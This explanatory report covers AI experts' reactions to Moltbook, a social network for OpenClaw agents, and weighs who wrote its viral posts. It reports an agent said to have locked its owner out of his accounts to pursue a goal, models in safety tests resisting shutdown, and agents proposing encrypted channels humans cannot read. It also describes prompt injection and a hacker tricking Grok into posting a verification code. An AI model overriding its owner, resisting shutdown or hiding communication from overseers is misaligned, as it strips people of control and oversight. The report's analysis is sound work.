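# How AI Experts and Developers Reacted to Moltbook, the Social Network for AI Agents

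## What Moltbook was and how a post reached it

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as an internet forum where AI agents were meant to post, comment and vote, while people could only read. Within days, screenshots of its stranger posts had spread across social media, showing agents that appeared to propose private languages, start a religion and complain about their owners. AI researchers, company staff, security specialists and safety organizations disagreed in public about what such posts meant. Much of the disagreement was about who or what had written them, which was very hard to determine because of how the site worked.

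### Agents and OpenClaw

An agent is a language model together with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, often on a schedule. A chatbot returns an answer and stops, while an agent runs in a loop, which the computer scientist Shaanan Cohney (2026) describes in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*. The model's output includes a command, the software runs it on a computer and pastes the result back in, and the model treats the result as if the user had typed it and generates another output. The loop runs until the task appears complete, and the user gets a final message only after that.

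OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that packages this loop as a personal assistant. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, objected to the name, and the project became Moltbot and then, within days, OpenClaw. The names "Moltbook" and "molty", the site's word for an agent, refer to the way lobsters molt. The program runs in the background on its owner's machine and takes requests through ordinary messaging apps. It can open files and run commands. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?*, it can also operate browsers, email inboxes and smart-home controls.

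OpenClaw does not include a language model, so the owner connects it to one from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. Tharin Pillay (2026) reported in *Moltbook Is a Social Network for AI Bots. Here’s How It Works* that most Moltbook agents seemed to run on Claude Opus 4.5. The apparent crowd was therefore largely one model with many different settings and histories.

Those settings are plain text files. In SOUL.md the owner can describe the agent's personality, values and manner of speaking, and the agent reads the file at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from Bau Lab, a research group that runs such agents. MEMORY.md carries notes from one session to the next. HEARTBEAT.md lists recurring tasks that the agent does on a timer. Owners can also teach an agent to do something new by adding a "skill", which consists of instruction files and sometimes scripts,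 and Moltbook reached agents this way.

### How Schlicht and his agent built the site

Matt Schlicht runs Octane AI, which sells AI shopping assistants to online stores. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, he set up OpenClaw on a Mac mini bought for the purpose and named the resulting agent Clawd Clawderberg, a play on Mark Zuckerberg's name. He then described to it a Reddit-like network where only agents could post directly. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the agent wrote the site from scratch on his instructions. Schlicht told the New York Times that he wanted his agent to have a purpose beyond "managing to-dos or answering emails".

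Moltbook had most of Reddit's features, including posts with comments, upvotes and downvotes, a running score called karma, and thousands of topic forums called submolts, whose names began with "m/". Human visitors could see the voting buttons but could not click them.

### From owner to post

In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the British programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the site's homepage as it stood on 30 January. The homepage listed three steps for registering an agent. First, the owner sent the agent a one-line message telling it to read skill.md, a file on Moltbook's server, and follow its instructions. The agent then signed up and sent the owner a claim link. Finally, the owner posted on X to prove ownership.

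An early version of Moltbook's skill file, 1.7.0, describes those steps in more detail. To register, the agent sent a name and a short description to the site's programming interface, or API, which is a set of web addresses through which programs give a site commands. The server returned a claim link, a verification code and an API key. The key works like a password, so the server treats any request that carries it as coming from that agent. The owner then published a short message on X and pasted its address into Moltbook. Tom's Guide's *1.6 million AI bots are on Moltbook* gives the message as "I'm claiming my AI agent" followed by the agent's name and the code. The stated rule was one agent per X account. This process established that somebody with an X account had claimed the agent, but it did not test whether a language model would be writing the posts.

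The skill file next told the agent to schedule its visits by adding an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md. Under that entry, if at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent would fetch a second file from Moltbook's server and follow it. That file was a checklist covering the feed, possible replies and possible new posts. Because agents fetched it again on each visit, Moltbook's operators could change the behavior of thousands of agents by editing one page. They did so within days. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared archived copies of the files and found that the interval dropped from four hours to thirty minutes on 5 February. The skill file also gave agents a reason to take part, telling them that communities need participation and urging them to "be the friend who shows up".

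To post, an agent sent the server its key, the name of a forum, a title and the text. It did not have to wait for the timer, and the site's instructions allowed its owner to direct its posts. The skill file had a section headed "Your Human Can Ask Anytime", with instructions to post, reply or upvote whenever the owner asked, and sample requests such as "Post about what we did today".

### Four ways a post could arise

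There are four ways a post like "We need somewhere to talk where our humans can't read along" (an invented example) could appear on Moltbook under an agent's name.

The agent's owner may have sent a post directly, without a model writing any of it. Anyone with the agent's key can type the posting command into a terminal, and Cohney points out that nothing prevents this. In a 31 January message that Tom's Guide reproduces, one X user claimed to have done it in about thirty seconds.

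Or the owner may have written the post, messaged it to the agent, and told the agent to publish it word for word. The agent would still run the command that published it.

When an owner steers an agent, the model still chooses the words. The owner might write in SOUL.md that the agent resents surveillance, or just ask for a post about private channels. Cohney suspected that something like this was behind the site's religions, since an owner who found the idea entertaining could give an agent all the details in advance.

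Finally, the agent may have written the sentence without being told what to say. In that case, its owner only told it to join, and on a scheduled visit it read a thread in which other accounts complained about humans taking screenshots, then generated a reply. People would still have influenced that reply, because participating was on the checklist and some posts in the thread may have come from people. The model's training would also have influenced it. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, told Kaitlyn Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, that models have learned from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post something will produce what looks like a Reddit comment full of AI tropes.

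In all four cases, a reader sees an agent's name, the sentence and a count of votes. The request that reaches Moltbook's server can also look the same. Jamieson O'Reilly, a hacker who probed the site in its first week, told Hayden Field (2026), in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, that the human share of the viral posts was "close to impossible to measure", because text arrived through an API with no record of what had generated it. Moltbook's later checks did little to solve this problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that on 25 February the site began to require a math puzzle before a new post became visible. The security company 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, noted that a person could get past the site's CAPTCHA by hand or with a language model's help.

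A post is human-seeded if a person wrote, dictated or steered it, even though an agent's account published it. Attribution means telling these posts apart from those an agent generated without that involvement. Nearly everyone who looked closely expected Moltbook to contain both. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Scott Alexander argued that people had not typed all of it, because comments arrived too quickly and in too large a number, and because his own agent wrote similar comments when he asked it to take part. He added that any particularly interesting post might still be human-initiated. Both points can be true, since evidence that models write this way in bulk does not show who wrote the post in one famous screenshot.

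### What the posts were about

The site became famous for autonomy posts, meaning posts about independence, secrecy, consciousness or grievances against humans. According to Platformer, after one agent's account complained that "the humans are screenshotting us", others proposed an "agent-only language for private communication". In other threads, accounts discussed encrypted channels that human overseers could not decode. Some accounts complained about unpaid labor, and Alexander thought some posts in a forum called m/agentlegaladvice were adversarial toward the agents' own users.

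The best-known creation was Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion with five tenets and a scripture, the Book of Molt. An account named RenBot founded it and appointed 64 prophets in one day, according to Emre Çıtak's *Moltbook hits 1.5 million users in 4 days* (2026). A person who claimed to own the founding agent said it had begun the religion "while I slept".

Much of the site was more mundane. When Alexander looked, within days of the launch, the most-upvoted post described a routine coding task done well. The second, in Chinese, was about the trouble agents have when software compresses their earlier context to save space. Willison found "science fiction slop" about consciousness, but also useful tips, including one agent's guide to controlling an Android phone remotely. Agents shared affectionate stories about their owners in m/blesstheirhearts.

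10a Labs later sorted by topic 4,943 posts from the first seventeen days, all with more than fifty comments. The largest group, at 5.9 percent, dealt with memory and context, and the next, at 4.0 percent, with karma and how the platform rewarded posts. A group on the ethics and governance of autonomous agents made up 1.0 percent. Groups about philosophy and identity drew unusually high engagement for their size, which may help explain why outsiders saw so many such posts.

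Moltbook also carried a lot of spam. Over the forty days to 9 March, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the forum m/general held 63.4 percent of all posts, and 64.1 percent of the posts in it were automated messages for minting cryptocurrency tokens, so these messages made up about two fifths of everything posted on Moltbook in the period. Other accounts promoted coins or ran scams.

### The growth figures

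Willison's screenshot of the homepage on 30 January showed 32,912 agents, 2,364 submolts (forums), 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. Çıtak reported that by 8 p.m. on 1 February, registrations had passed 1.5 million and posts had reached 62,499. On 2 February the claimed total was still 1.5 million agents, and Platformer reported more than 124,000 posts and nearly 15,000 submolts. By 5 February the site's claimed total was more than 1.6 million agents.

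Far fewer agents posted than registered. Even if each of the 62,499 posts had come from a different account, about 96 percent of the agents registered by the evening of 1 February would not have posted. Signing up took a single request with no login, so a short script could create accounts in bulk, and Pillay cites one user who claimed to have registered 500,000. The security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected data until 9 March, counted 120,811 accounts that had posted. That was a large number for a site less than six weeks old, but less than a tenth of the advertised population.

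### Three readings

People who followed the site mostly took one of three views, and some held more than one. The alarm reading is that the posts showed, or at least foreshadowed, agents organizing outside human control. The theater reading is that the posts were human-seeded or imitative and were weak evidence of AI autonomy. *On Moltbook* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, quotes a description of them as "more puppetry than autonomy". The security reading is that, whatever the posts contained, the real danger was exposed data and agents that strangers could hijack, chiefly by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text an agent reads so that it follows them instead of its owner's.

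## The first days: wonder and alarm, 28 to 31 January 2026

Most of the famous early reactions date from Friday 30 and Saturday 31 January. On the Friday, Moltbook's X account announced 2,129 agents and more than 10,000 posts in 48 hours, adding "now it feels like the beginning of something real" (quoted in Elizabeth Nolan Brown, *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook*, 2026). By then several well-known writers on AI were browsing the site, and not all of them were frightened by it.

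### Scott Alexander's tour and trial

Scott Alexander enjoyed reading Moltbook and was still at it at 3:30 that morning while writing *Best Of Moltbook* for Astral Codex Ten. He stopped only when the site became too slow to use. One agent, whose owner had moved it to a different language model, described what the change was like. Alexander wondered whether it had noticed a difference in its own output or had just read somebody's opinion of the new model. Another agent, which reminded an Indonesian family to pray five times a day, replied with an Islamic view of the subject. Alexander thought its daily work had put it into an Islamic frame of mind, at least until its context changed, but he did not conclude that it had a religion.

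An agent called Emma told a story about the previous year that looked impossible to Alexander because OpenClaw was so new. Other agents doubted it too. He then found an eight-month-old Reddit comment by Emma's owner that matched the story and gave the assistant's name as Emma, so the story was apparently true. He could not work out how the agent had "remembered" it, or whether the owner had suggested the post.

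Alexander called the site "a perfectly bent mirror where everyone can see what they want". Like Mollick, he thought training on Reddit had made models good at imitating its users. But he thought it was new for each agent to play itself, an AI with a particular owner and particular jobs. He called the agents' output "the work of a bizarre and beautiful new lifeform", though he did not claim that they were conscious.

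In a small trial, he had his own copy of Claude join in, and he judged its comments to be much like everyone else's. This counts against the strongest skeptical view, that people must have typed nearly everything. An ordinary agent could write typical Moltbook comments when told to join in, so readers had no special reason to suspect that a person had written one.

The trial can't support much more than that. It involved one agent, and Alexander judged the likeness himself, knowing which comments were his agent's. The agent could also read the existing threads, so it may have been copying a style that people had introduced. Alexander was comparing comments in general, whereas people had picked the alarming posts out of thousands because they were so strange. To learn whether agents propose secret languages unasked, he would have needed to give many agents neutral instructions and count how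 many did it.

Alexander also asked the agent whether its comments were sincere. The agent, which was fixing files for his game mod at the time, replied that a post about the gap between sessions had seemed to resonate with its situation. It described its comments as "not purely performative, but I can't claim certainty about what's underneath it either". Alexander observed that this doesn't settle the question, because nobody knows how to interpret the agent's answer either.

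### Fascination without fear

Willison called Moltbook the most interesting place on the internet in the title of his post the same day. He wrote that browsing it was "so much fun". His favorite post came from an agent that reported being unable to explain how the PlayStation 2's disc protection worked, because its output went wrong whenever it tried. Willison thought it had run into Anthropic's content filter. He had serious security worries about what strangers could make agents do, but he showed no fear that the agents were plotting.

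Willison was blunter in an interview that the New York Times published on 2 February, saying that "most of it is complete slop". He reproduced the passage on his blog, including his explanation that the conspiratorial chatter came from science fiction the models had absorbed in training. His first post had already called the musings on consciousness slop. He still found the site interesting, and told the Times that it was evidence of how much more powerful agents had become in a few months.

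The pseudonymous researcher Janus, who had earlier run a project in which language-model bots talked with people and one another, found Moltbook unsurprising. According to Platformer, the bots in that project once tried to stage a revolution, then backed out and tried to hide the evidence. Alexander knew Janus's work well but was still surprised by Moltbook.

The AI policy writer Dean Ball, who said he had not looked closely, called the site "cute and entirely unsurprising", but he expected people to create enormous numbers of such agent societies and thought somebody would have to set rules for them. He asked, for instance, whether agents should be able to buy cloud services unless a person had authorized the purchase and accepted legal liability.

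### Karpathy, Musk and the singularity

Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla with about 1.9 million followers on X, wrote the post that did most to define the alarm. On 30 January he called Moltbook "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing I have seen recently". In AI circles "takeoff" means a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence. He wrote that people's agents were "self-organizing" and even discussing how to speak privately. The origin of the screenshot he shared with the post was soon disputed.

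That same day an X user reported that several agents had proposed an "agent-only language" free of human oversight, and concluded, "We're COOKED." The investor Bill Ackman replied "This is frightening" and asked Elon Musk for his view, according to The Daily Wire. Musk answered "Concerning." When Bill Lee, a board member of the cryptocurrency company BitGo, wrote "We're in the singularity", Musk replied "Yeah." On Saturday he replied to Karpathy, "Just the very early stages of the singularity", and added that humanity uses less than a billionth of the Sun's power.

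In *Elon Musk warns a new social network...*, Jason Ma (2026) explains the term "singularity" as a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and improves itself. The futurist Ray Kurzweil uses it to mean a merger of human and artificial intelligence, which he expects by 2045. Musk did not say which he meant, and he gave no argument. His remark about the Sun makes his post sound more like a comment on the long run than a warning about a forum.

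By Ma's definition, Moltbook was weak evidence of the singularity. Another X user, Itamar Golan, pointed to a bot that had created a community for reporting the site's bugs, and wrote that we might already be living in the singularity. But fixing those bugs would improve the website without changing the models behind the agents.

Some of the alarm came from violent text. Frank Landymore reported in *Alarm Grows as Social Network Entirely for AI Starts Plotting Against Humans* that the investor Bryan Johnson had shared a screenshot of an "AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which described humans as a plague, and had called it "terrifying". Other people were frightened by how human the agents seemed. One reader of Alexander's essay wrote that it had moved them from seeing AI as "a potential threat worth monitoring" to "dear God, what have we done?" Another called for killing the AIs at once if they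 were nearing consciousness. Alexander was surprised that cute and relatable behavior had frightened someone who had generally doubted the case for AI safety.

### The current point and the slope

Late on Friday Karpathy answered people who accused him of overhyping the site. He noted that reactions had ranged from "how is this interesting at all" to "it's so over". He conceded that much of the activity was spam, scams, slop and cryptocurrency promotion, that there were prompt injection attacks, and that many posts were "explicitly prompted and fake", designed to turn attention into advertising revenue. He also acknowledged that people had set language models talking to each other before. He called the site a "dumpster fire" and advised people not to run the software. He had run his own agent in an isolated computing environment and wrote that "even then I was scared".

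The rest of his post defended his interest. By the site's count, some 150,000 agents now shared what he called a "global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad", a common place where they could all read and write. Each was fairly capable and had its own data, tools and instructions, and he thought a network of that size was unprecedented. He attributed much of the disagreement to some people looking at the current state of things and others at where they were heading. He thought the network was a mess now, but that the side effects of linking agents would be very hard to predict as they became more capable and more numerous.

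He offered some guesses about those effects:

- text that spreads from agent to agent like a virus
- better methods of breaking models' safety training
- large numbers of agents misbehaving in the same way at once, like a botnet
- delusions, in agents and in people

He doubted that a coordinated Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, was coming, though he thought Moltbook resembled a "toddler version" of the early stages in such stories. He was sure, however, that there was "a complete mess of a computer security nightmare at scale". He ended by admitting that he might be overhyping the present, but added, "I am not overhyping large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle".

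A week later Fortune (2026) wrote that Karpathy had "backtracked his enthusiasm", quoting his dumpster fire remark. That description is only partly fair. His admission that many posts were prompted undercuts his earlier description of agents "self-organizing". But he kept his forecast, which never depended on the posts about autonomy being authentic, because malicious text can spread through a network of agents even if humans prompted those posts.

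The forecast had a different weakness. Judging a slope requires measurements from more than one time, and the site was only two days old. The figure of 150,000 was also unreliable, because a script could register accounts in bulk. Alexander offered a better measure, the length of tasks a model can complete, in a second essay on 2 February, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* (2026). Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind most of the agents, could complete about half of the tasks that take a person four hours, and on programming tasks the length that models could handle was doubling roughly every five months. If the trend held, it would reach a 160-hour working month in a little over two years. Alexander acknowledged that people dispute how far the measure applies outside programming.

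### Acting as if

In Marginal Revolution's *The Bots are Awakening* (2026), Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, argued that for many questions, though not all, it doesn't matter whether AIs have real desires. What matters, he wrote, is that they are "acting as if they were conscious, with real wants, goals and aspirations". He expected readers to object that language models only repeat what they learned from people, which he thought was false.

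This is sound as a general principle. If an agent with access to its owner's email plays a resentful assistant and deletes the inbox, the email is gone whether or not the agent felt any resentment. But the principle is about actions, and the agents on Moltbook mostly just talked.

Alexander's second essay tests the difference by asking whether agents later act on what they say. If an agent complains that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site, does it avoid cryptocurrency when its owner lets it choose between that and another project? If agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, do they stop using tools in their ordinary work? Alexander's verdict, after a long weekend of reading, was "not too real yet". Most of the projects that agents announced had attracted nobody but their founder. In a few cases one or two others had promised to help, with no lasting effect.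 He suspected that people were keeping the exceptions going. In the most dramatic story of an agent taking action, one told to "save the environment" had locked its owner out of his accounts. Alexander took the story for performance art.

Another difficulty is that treating a system as if it had goals helps predict its behavior only if one picks the right goals. Tabarrok himself reprinted a post in which an agent called for private spaces and recommended ClaudeConnect, an app for encrypted messages between agents. The post is ominous if the agent was acting as if it wanted privacy. But Alexander learned that the agent's owner had created the app, and an agent acting as if it wanted to promote its owner's product could have written the same words. Telling which goal fit required knowing what the owner had asked for.

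Tabarrok also claimed that the emerging superintelligence was a network, not a single machine. He argued that human intelligence exploded over the last few centuries because people became better connected, not because individuals became much smarter. Being connected helps people partly because they know different things. Most Moltbook agents, however, ran on the same model, and Alexander had asked in his first essay why one of them would know a trick that another did not. They might pick up tricks from their own projects, and the guide to controlling an Android phone, which Tabarrok also reprinted, looks like an example. But agents also invented experiences. One thanked another for a workflow that had spared it "weeks" of debate about software design, and Alexander almost believed it until he reflected that no agent could spend weeks thinking about such a thing.

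### Whether agents could radicalize one another

Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist, wrote on X that stories of AI doom usually involve one godlike intelligence, but Moltbook suggested that a group of AIs with moderate abilities "could self-radicalize toward an attempted Skynet collaboration". His column of 31 January, *Pay More Attention to A.I.*, was milder. Douthat (2026) compared the public to Europeans around 1500, who had to judge the New World from the reports of adventurers with reasons to exaggerate. He invited skeptics to spend some time on Moltbook. "No, it's not Skynet," he wrote, but he took it as a sign that "we're going somewhere strange at a very rapid speed". He added that he was not a coder and relied on other people's testimony.

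The process he feared could occur only if agents influenced one another, the influence lasted, and they then acted together. Early data suggested little conversation. Santiago Ramos, in a newsletter collecting reactions to the site, quotes the Columbia University professor David Holtz, who found that 93.5 percent of comments received no reply and that no thread went more than five levels deep. Agents could still have influenced one another, because an agent can absorb a post without answering it.

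Alexander did find one idea that passed from one agent to another and persisted. An agent called Eudaemon_0 picked up an Islamic distinction between sincerity and showing off from the agent that gave prayer reminders, and brought it up so often that Alexander called Eudaemon_0 obsessed. He guessed that a messaging app was keeping the idea permanently in the agent's context, and he knew of no other agent that had done anything similar. The idea was harmless, but a grievance could presumably spread the same way.

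Joint action was even rarer. One agent proposed that agents strike on 1 March by switching to open-source models for 24 hours, and by 2 February two others had offered to join. Most agents were reluctant even to call themselves workers.

Agreement between agents would not prove that they had persuaded each other, because agents that share a model tend to say similar things without influencing each other. Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, was calm for a related reason. In Marginal Revolution's *My Free Press column on Moltbook*, he cited measurements by Rohit Krishnan, who found the bots constantly returning to a few favorite subjects. Cowen predicted that, given enough time, they would say virtually everything, "including conspiracy talk". A shared model still creates a danger, closer to Karpathy's botnet than to Douthat's conspiracy, because a text that pushes one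 agent into bad behavior may well work on thousands of others.

### Whether talk of secrecy was coordination

Posts about secrecy caused the most fear. In Tabarrok's example, the agent called for encryption "so nobody (not the server, not even the humans) can read" what agents said to each other, unless they chose to share it. In another screenshot, an agent asked why agents communicated in English. Many people who shared these posts treated them as the start of a plot.

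This has some merit, since agents that wanted a private channel would first have to find one another, and a public forum is a natural place to do it. But posting a call for secrecy in plain English on a site built for people to watch is a poor way to hide. Agents could also already send direct messages on Moltbook, though the encryption post's author complained that the platform could read them.

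Eudaemon_0, which had written that post, replied to Karpathy on X that people had misread it. It said the encryption was meant to keep out third parties and that its owner "can read everything I write". This is hard to reconcile with "not even the humans", and a plotting agent would have reason to say the same thing. Alexander still thought the episode showed excessive loyalty to an owner more than rebellion, perhaps with a human directly controlling some of the agent's behavior.

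He also saw an advantage in the agents talking in the open. In *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, AI agents can plot when they exchange data that people cannot read, but overseers have a chance to catch misbehavior early if the agents have to use something like an office chat program. People could read most of what agents posted on Moltbook. But if any agents moved to an encrypted channel, people watching the forum would have seen only the invitation, so they could not rule out coordination elsewhere. Outsiders could at least look into who owned the accounts that posted the invitations.

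## Tracing the most-shared posts back to people

Harlan Stewart looked into the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. "A lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake," he wrote on X, in a message that 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI* reproduces. He traced two of the screenshots to people who were marketing AI messaging apps, and he reported that the third showed "a post that doesn't exist".

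Brown describes three widely shared posts of this kind. One proposed an agent-only language, another asked why agents used English, and the third called for private spaces. According to Stewart, the bot behind one suggestion for a new language belonged to a man who was promoting an app for messages between AIs. Brown says only that the missing post proposed private communication, which could describe more than one of the three. The agent Eudaemon_0 publicly acknowledged writing the call for private spaces, so the missing post was probably one of the two about language.

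Outsiders could often find an agent's owner because the owner had to claim the agent on X. Finding that the owner had something to sell showed a motive, but not who chose the words. The owner could have dictated the post or asked for publicity, but an agent that spent its days helping to build a messaging app might also bring up messaging unasked. An X user who tracked down the owner of one agent that had raised the language question reported that the owner had not prompted it. The agent wrote that the aim was only a more efficient language, but neither account came from a disinterested source.

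The missing post is harder to judge. Anyone can edit the text of a web page in a browser and take a screenshot, so the post would have been easy to fake. But Moltbook was hard to search, and someone could have deleted a real post before Stewart looked for it. Brown wrote, more cautiously than Stewart, that it "may have never existed". 9to5Mac was less cautious and reported that Stewart had found the widely cited posts to be fake, although two of his three findings concerned only who owned the accounts.

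Some people suspected Stewart's motives. Melinda Chu, a critic on X, accused MIRI, his employer, and effective altruists of playing the episode down for Anthropic's sake. That is hard to believe, because MIRI's main message is that AI could be catastrophic, and a frightening Moltbook would have supported its case better than a fake one. Stewart also told Field that scheming is a real concern.

### Eudaemon_0 and the post Karpathy shared

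The post calling for private spaces did the most to start the talk of conspiracy. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 January that it had raised fears of agents conspiring to go rogue. In the post, Eudaemon_0 wanted end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Alexander had learned that Eudaemon_0's owner built ClaudeConnect, the encrypted messaging app that the agent recommended.

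In its reply to Karpathy, Eudaemon_0 insisted that its owner could read everything and described itself as half of a "human-AI dyad". It wrote that it had reached the top of Moltbook's leaderboard in 48 hours "by working with my human every step of the way". If that is true, the agent succeeded by working with a person who had an app to promote, and a human probably prompted the post to some degree. But the owner could have written either the post or the reply.

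MIT Technology Review reported that the post Karpathy had shared "was written by a human pretending to be a bot", in a passage that Business Today (2026) quoted on 8 February. Business Today also quoted the post, whose author complained that whenever agents coordinate, "we perform for a public audience", including "whoever's watching the feed".

This was almost certainly Eudaemon_0's post. Both posts called for spaces that people could not observe, and Eudaemon_0 replied to Karpathy as the author of the post about encryption. The wording also matches. When Alexander described Eudaemon_0's campaign in Astral Codex Ten, he quoted it as wanting messages secure against "humans watching the feed".

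The accounts of who wrote it do not agree, however. Besides the agent's own claim and the magazine's, there are at least two others:

- Platformer reported that the screenshots Karpathy was quoting "turned out to be fake". If this means that the post never appeared on Moltbook, it conflicts with Eudaemon_0's acknowledgment. Platformer also reported that several posts about private communication seemed to be promoting commercial services, and that description fits the case much better.
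- Peter Girnus claimed to have written the manifesto Karpathy shared, and to have done it in 20 minutes, according to the magazine Complex. Nobody has verified this. For it to be true, either Girnus had access to Eudaemon_0's account or Karpathy shared something else.

For a time, anyone who found Moltbook's exposed database could post as any agent, so a stranger could have written the post. But Eudaemon_0 defended the post as its own, which makes a hijacking unlikely. The best-supported account is that the post was real and promoted the owner's product. Neither Stewart's finding nor the ownership of the app establishes that a person typed it, so MIT Technology Review's version may be right but goes beyond that evidence.

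### The account that belonged to Grok

One impostor had passed Moltbook's own identity check. Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly from its own X account. Jamieson O'Reilly, the hacker who was probing Moltbook's weaknesses, tricked Grok into posting the phrase that Moltbook used for verification, which let him claim an account he had named Grok-1. "Now I have control over the Grok account on Moltbook," he told Field.

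Alexander found a verified "Grok" account that had posted about Grok's love for Musk. He judged it fake, mainly because Grok lacked the software that an agent needs to post on Moltbook. Someone eventually admitted to setting up the account with "an exploit" but would not describe the method. Alexander guessed that asking Grok to repeat a verification message might have been enough. O'Reilly did something similar, so this may be the same account, though Alexander does not name the person who confessed.

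The trick exploited the claim process's assumption that if a code appears on a person's X account, that person probably posted it. But Grok's account replies to strangers, and a stranger can try to get it to include the code in a reply. Moltbook could therefore correctly record that Grok's X account had posted the code and still give the Moltbook account to somebody else.

Alexander also found a message to Moltbook that he believed really did come from Grok, because the person's request for it was so boring. Grok wrote that it could see the agents' resentment of "token slavery" and of memory wipes, which they saw as murder, and it urged them not to think in terms of "us vs them". Grok produced these popular Moltbook themes with little steering, although it was answering a question about a forum already full of them. A false identity on one account therefore doesn't mean that people must have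 invented the themes.

### Dictated threats and invented screenshots

Some users showed how they had made their agents sound menacing. According to The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?*, an X user called KookCapitalLLC posted screenshots on Sunday 1 February that showed the user directing a bot to publish a plan to "overthrow humanity". The user concluded that Moltbook was "just humans posting through the backend". A software engineer, 0xCygaar, had already guaranteed that people pretending to be AI were behind most of the top posts, and added that an agent left to itself "just posts random AI slop".

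The demonstration establishes where one threat came from and shows how easily anyone could produce another. It can't support the claim about most top posts, which The Daily Dot called unverifiable. Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at the security company Wiz, made the narrower point that because Moltbook accepted posts through an API, "you can literally post anything you want there", according to The Hans India's *Moltbook’s ‘AI Uprising’ Buzz Debunked*.

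People could also join in without anyone noticing. A researcher at the security company Tenable (2026) posed as a bot and worried about being exposed by typing errors or asked to prove they weren't human, but nobody seemed to notice. The researcher's first post, in the introductions forum, got no replies. The second, in m/general, immediately got three spam replies, including an invitation to join a church by running an installation command. Engadget reported that a Wired reporter also found it easy to pose as a bot with ChatGPT's help. These two cases show that a human could pass unnoticed, but not how many others did.

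Platformer reported that two other images that spread on X were fake. One seemed to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details. The other showed a CAPTCHA that agents had supposedly built to keep humans out, which asked visitors to click "verify" 10,000 times in less than a second. The Hans India describes a case in which a bot claimed to have taken over a credit card, but users noticed that the card number was invalid.

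An invalid card number is good evidence that no real card was exposed, but by itself it is weaker evidence of a human hoax, because language models also make up numbers. In a message that Brown quotes, one owner reported that his agent had posted about a conversation with "its human" that never took place, when he had not interacted with it at all. His guess that 90 percent of the anecdotes on Moltbook were untrue was only an impression, but his own case shows that an agent could invent a story without a person asking for it. Much of the debunking on X failed to separate the question of whether a story was true from the question of who wrote it.

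### The bot that was told to save the environment

Kat Woods told the most dramatic story, which she used to argue for a pause in AI development. In her account, a man known on X as Waldemar had given his agent the goal "save the environment". The agent, which posted under the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, began spamming Moltbook with long comments telling other agents to save water by writing less. People complained to Waldemar on X. When he tried to stop the agent, he was locked out of all his accounts.

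Waldemar's posts grew more desperate. He asked how to stop OpenClaw and wrote that he could not log in through SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely. He appealed to Yahoo for help. The agent was running on a friend's Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and the friend was not answering the phone. Meanwhile, the agent's account announced on Moltbook that it had locked out its human, with the explanation "Planetary survival > Admin privileges". After about four hours, the friend unplugged the computer. Waldemar declared the agent dead and announced a break from social media.

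Woods had three reasons for believing this. The agent certainly existed, since she had seen its spam all over the site. She also had a screenshot of the post about the lockout, although she could not find the original. And the behavior resembled what models had done in safety tests, where she wrote that some had even tried to kill people to avoid deactivation. She considered that it might be a hoax and wrote to Waldemar to ask, but got no answer.

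The first reason supports only the spamming, which nobody disputed. The second supports only the claim that there was an announcement, which Waldemar could have written or asked for. The third makes the story more plausible, because it shows that models sometimes resist shutdown in researchers' test scenarios, where no real lives are at stake. But a hoaxer who had read about those tests would tell the same story, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the lockout was real.

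Janus, a researcher who had seen the agent's posts, was undecided. Janus noted that other agents despised it for preaching economy while spamming every thread, and wrote that the episode could have been "a very well executed joke", "but maybe more likely not", or a joke that its owner had lost control of. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, guessed that somebody had engineered the episode for fun and attention and that it then went further than intended. He still thought that the same thing could happen by accident, and would at some point.

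Alexander was much more skeptical. He argued that locking out an owner would take far more intelligence and initiative than any other OpenClaw agent had shown, and he doubted that anyone would give an agent such a prompt. The second argument is weaker, since people were giving their agents all sorts of silly instructions that week. The strength of the first depends on how much the agent had to do. An agent with full control of a computer could block remote logins by changing one setting, but taking over all of its owner's accounts would be much harder. Alexander also described the spam differently from Woods. He took the comments for attempted prompt injections, meant to trick other agents into turning themselves off.

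None of them raised the more mundane possibility that a runaway program could have overloaded the small computer until it couldn't accept a login. The owner would then see an SSH failure that the agent had not intended.

The Hans India later reported that the supposed proof of a bot locking its owner out of his accounts was a Yahoo screenshot that had circulated online for years. The article does not name the bot, but Waldemar's appeal to Yahoo makes it likely that this was his case. If so, he or somebody promoting his story used someone else's screenshot. That would seriously weaken his claim about the accounts, which rested almost entirely on his word, though he could still have lost some control over the Raspberry Pi. The agent's command history and the computer's login records could have settled the matter, but the people arguing about it had neither.

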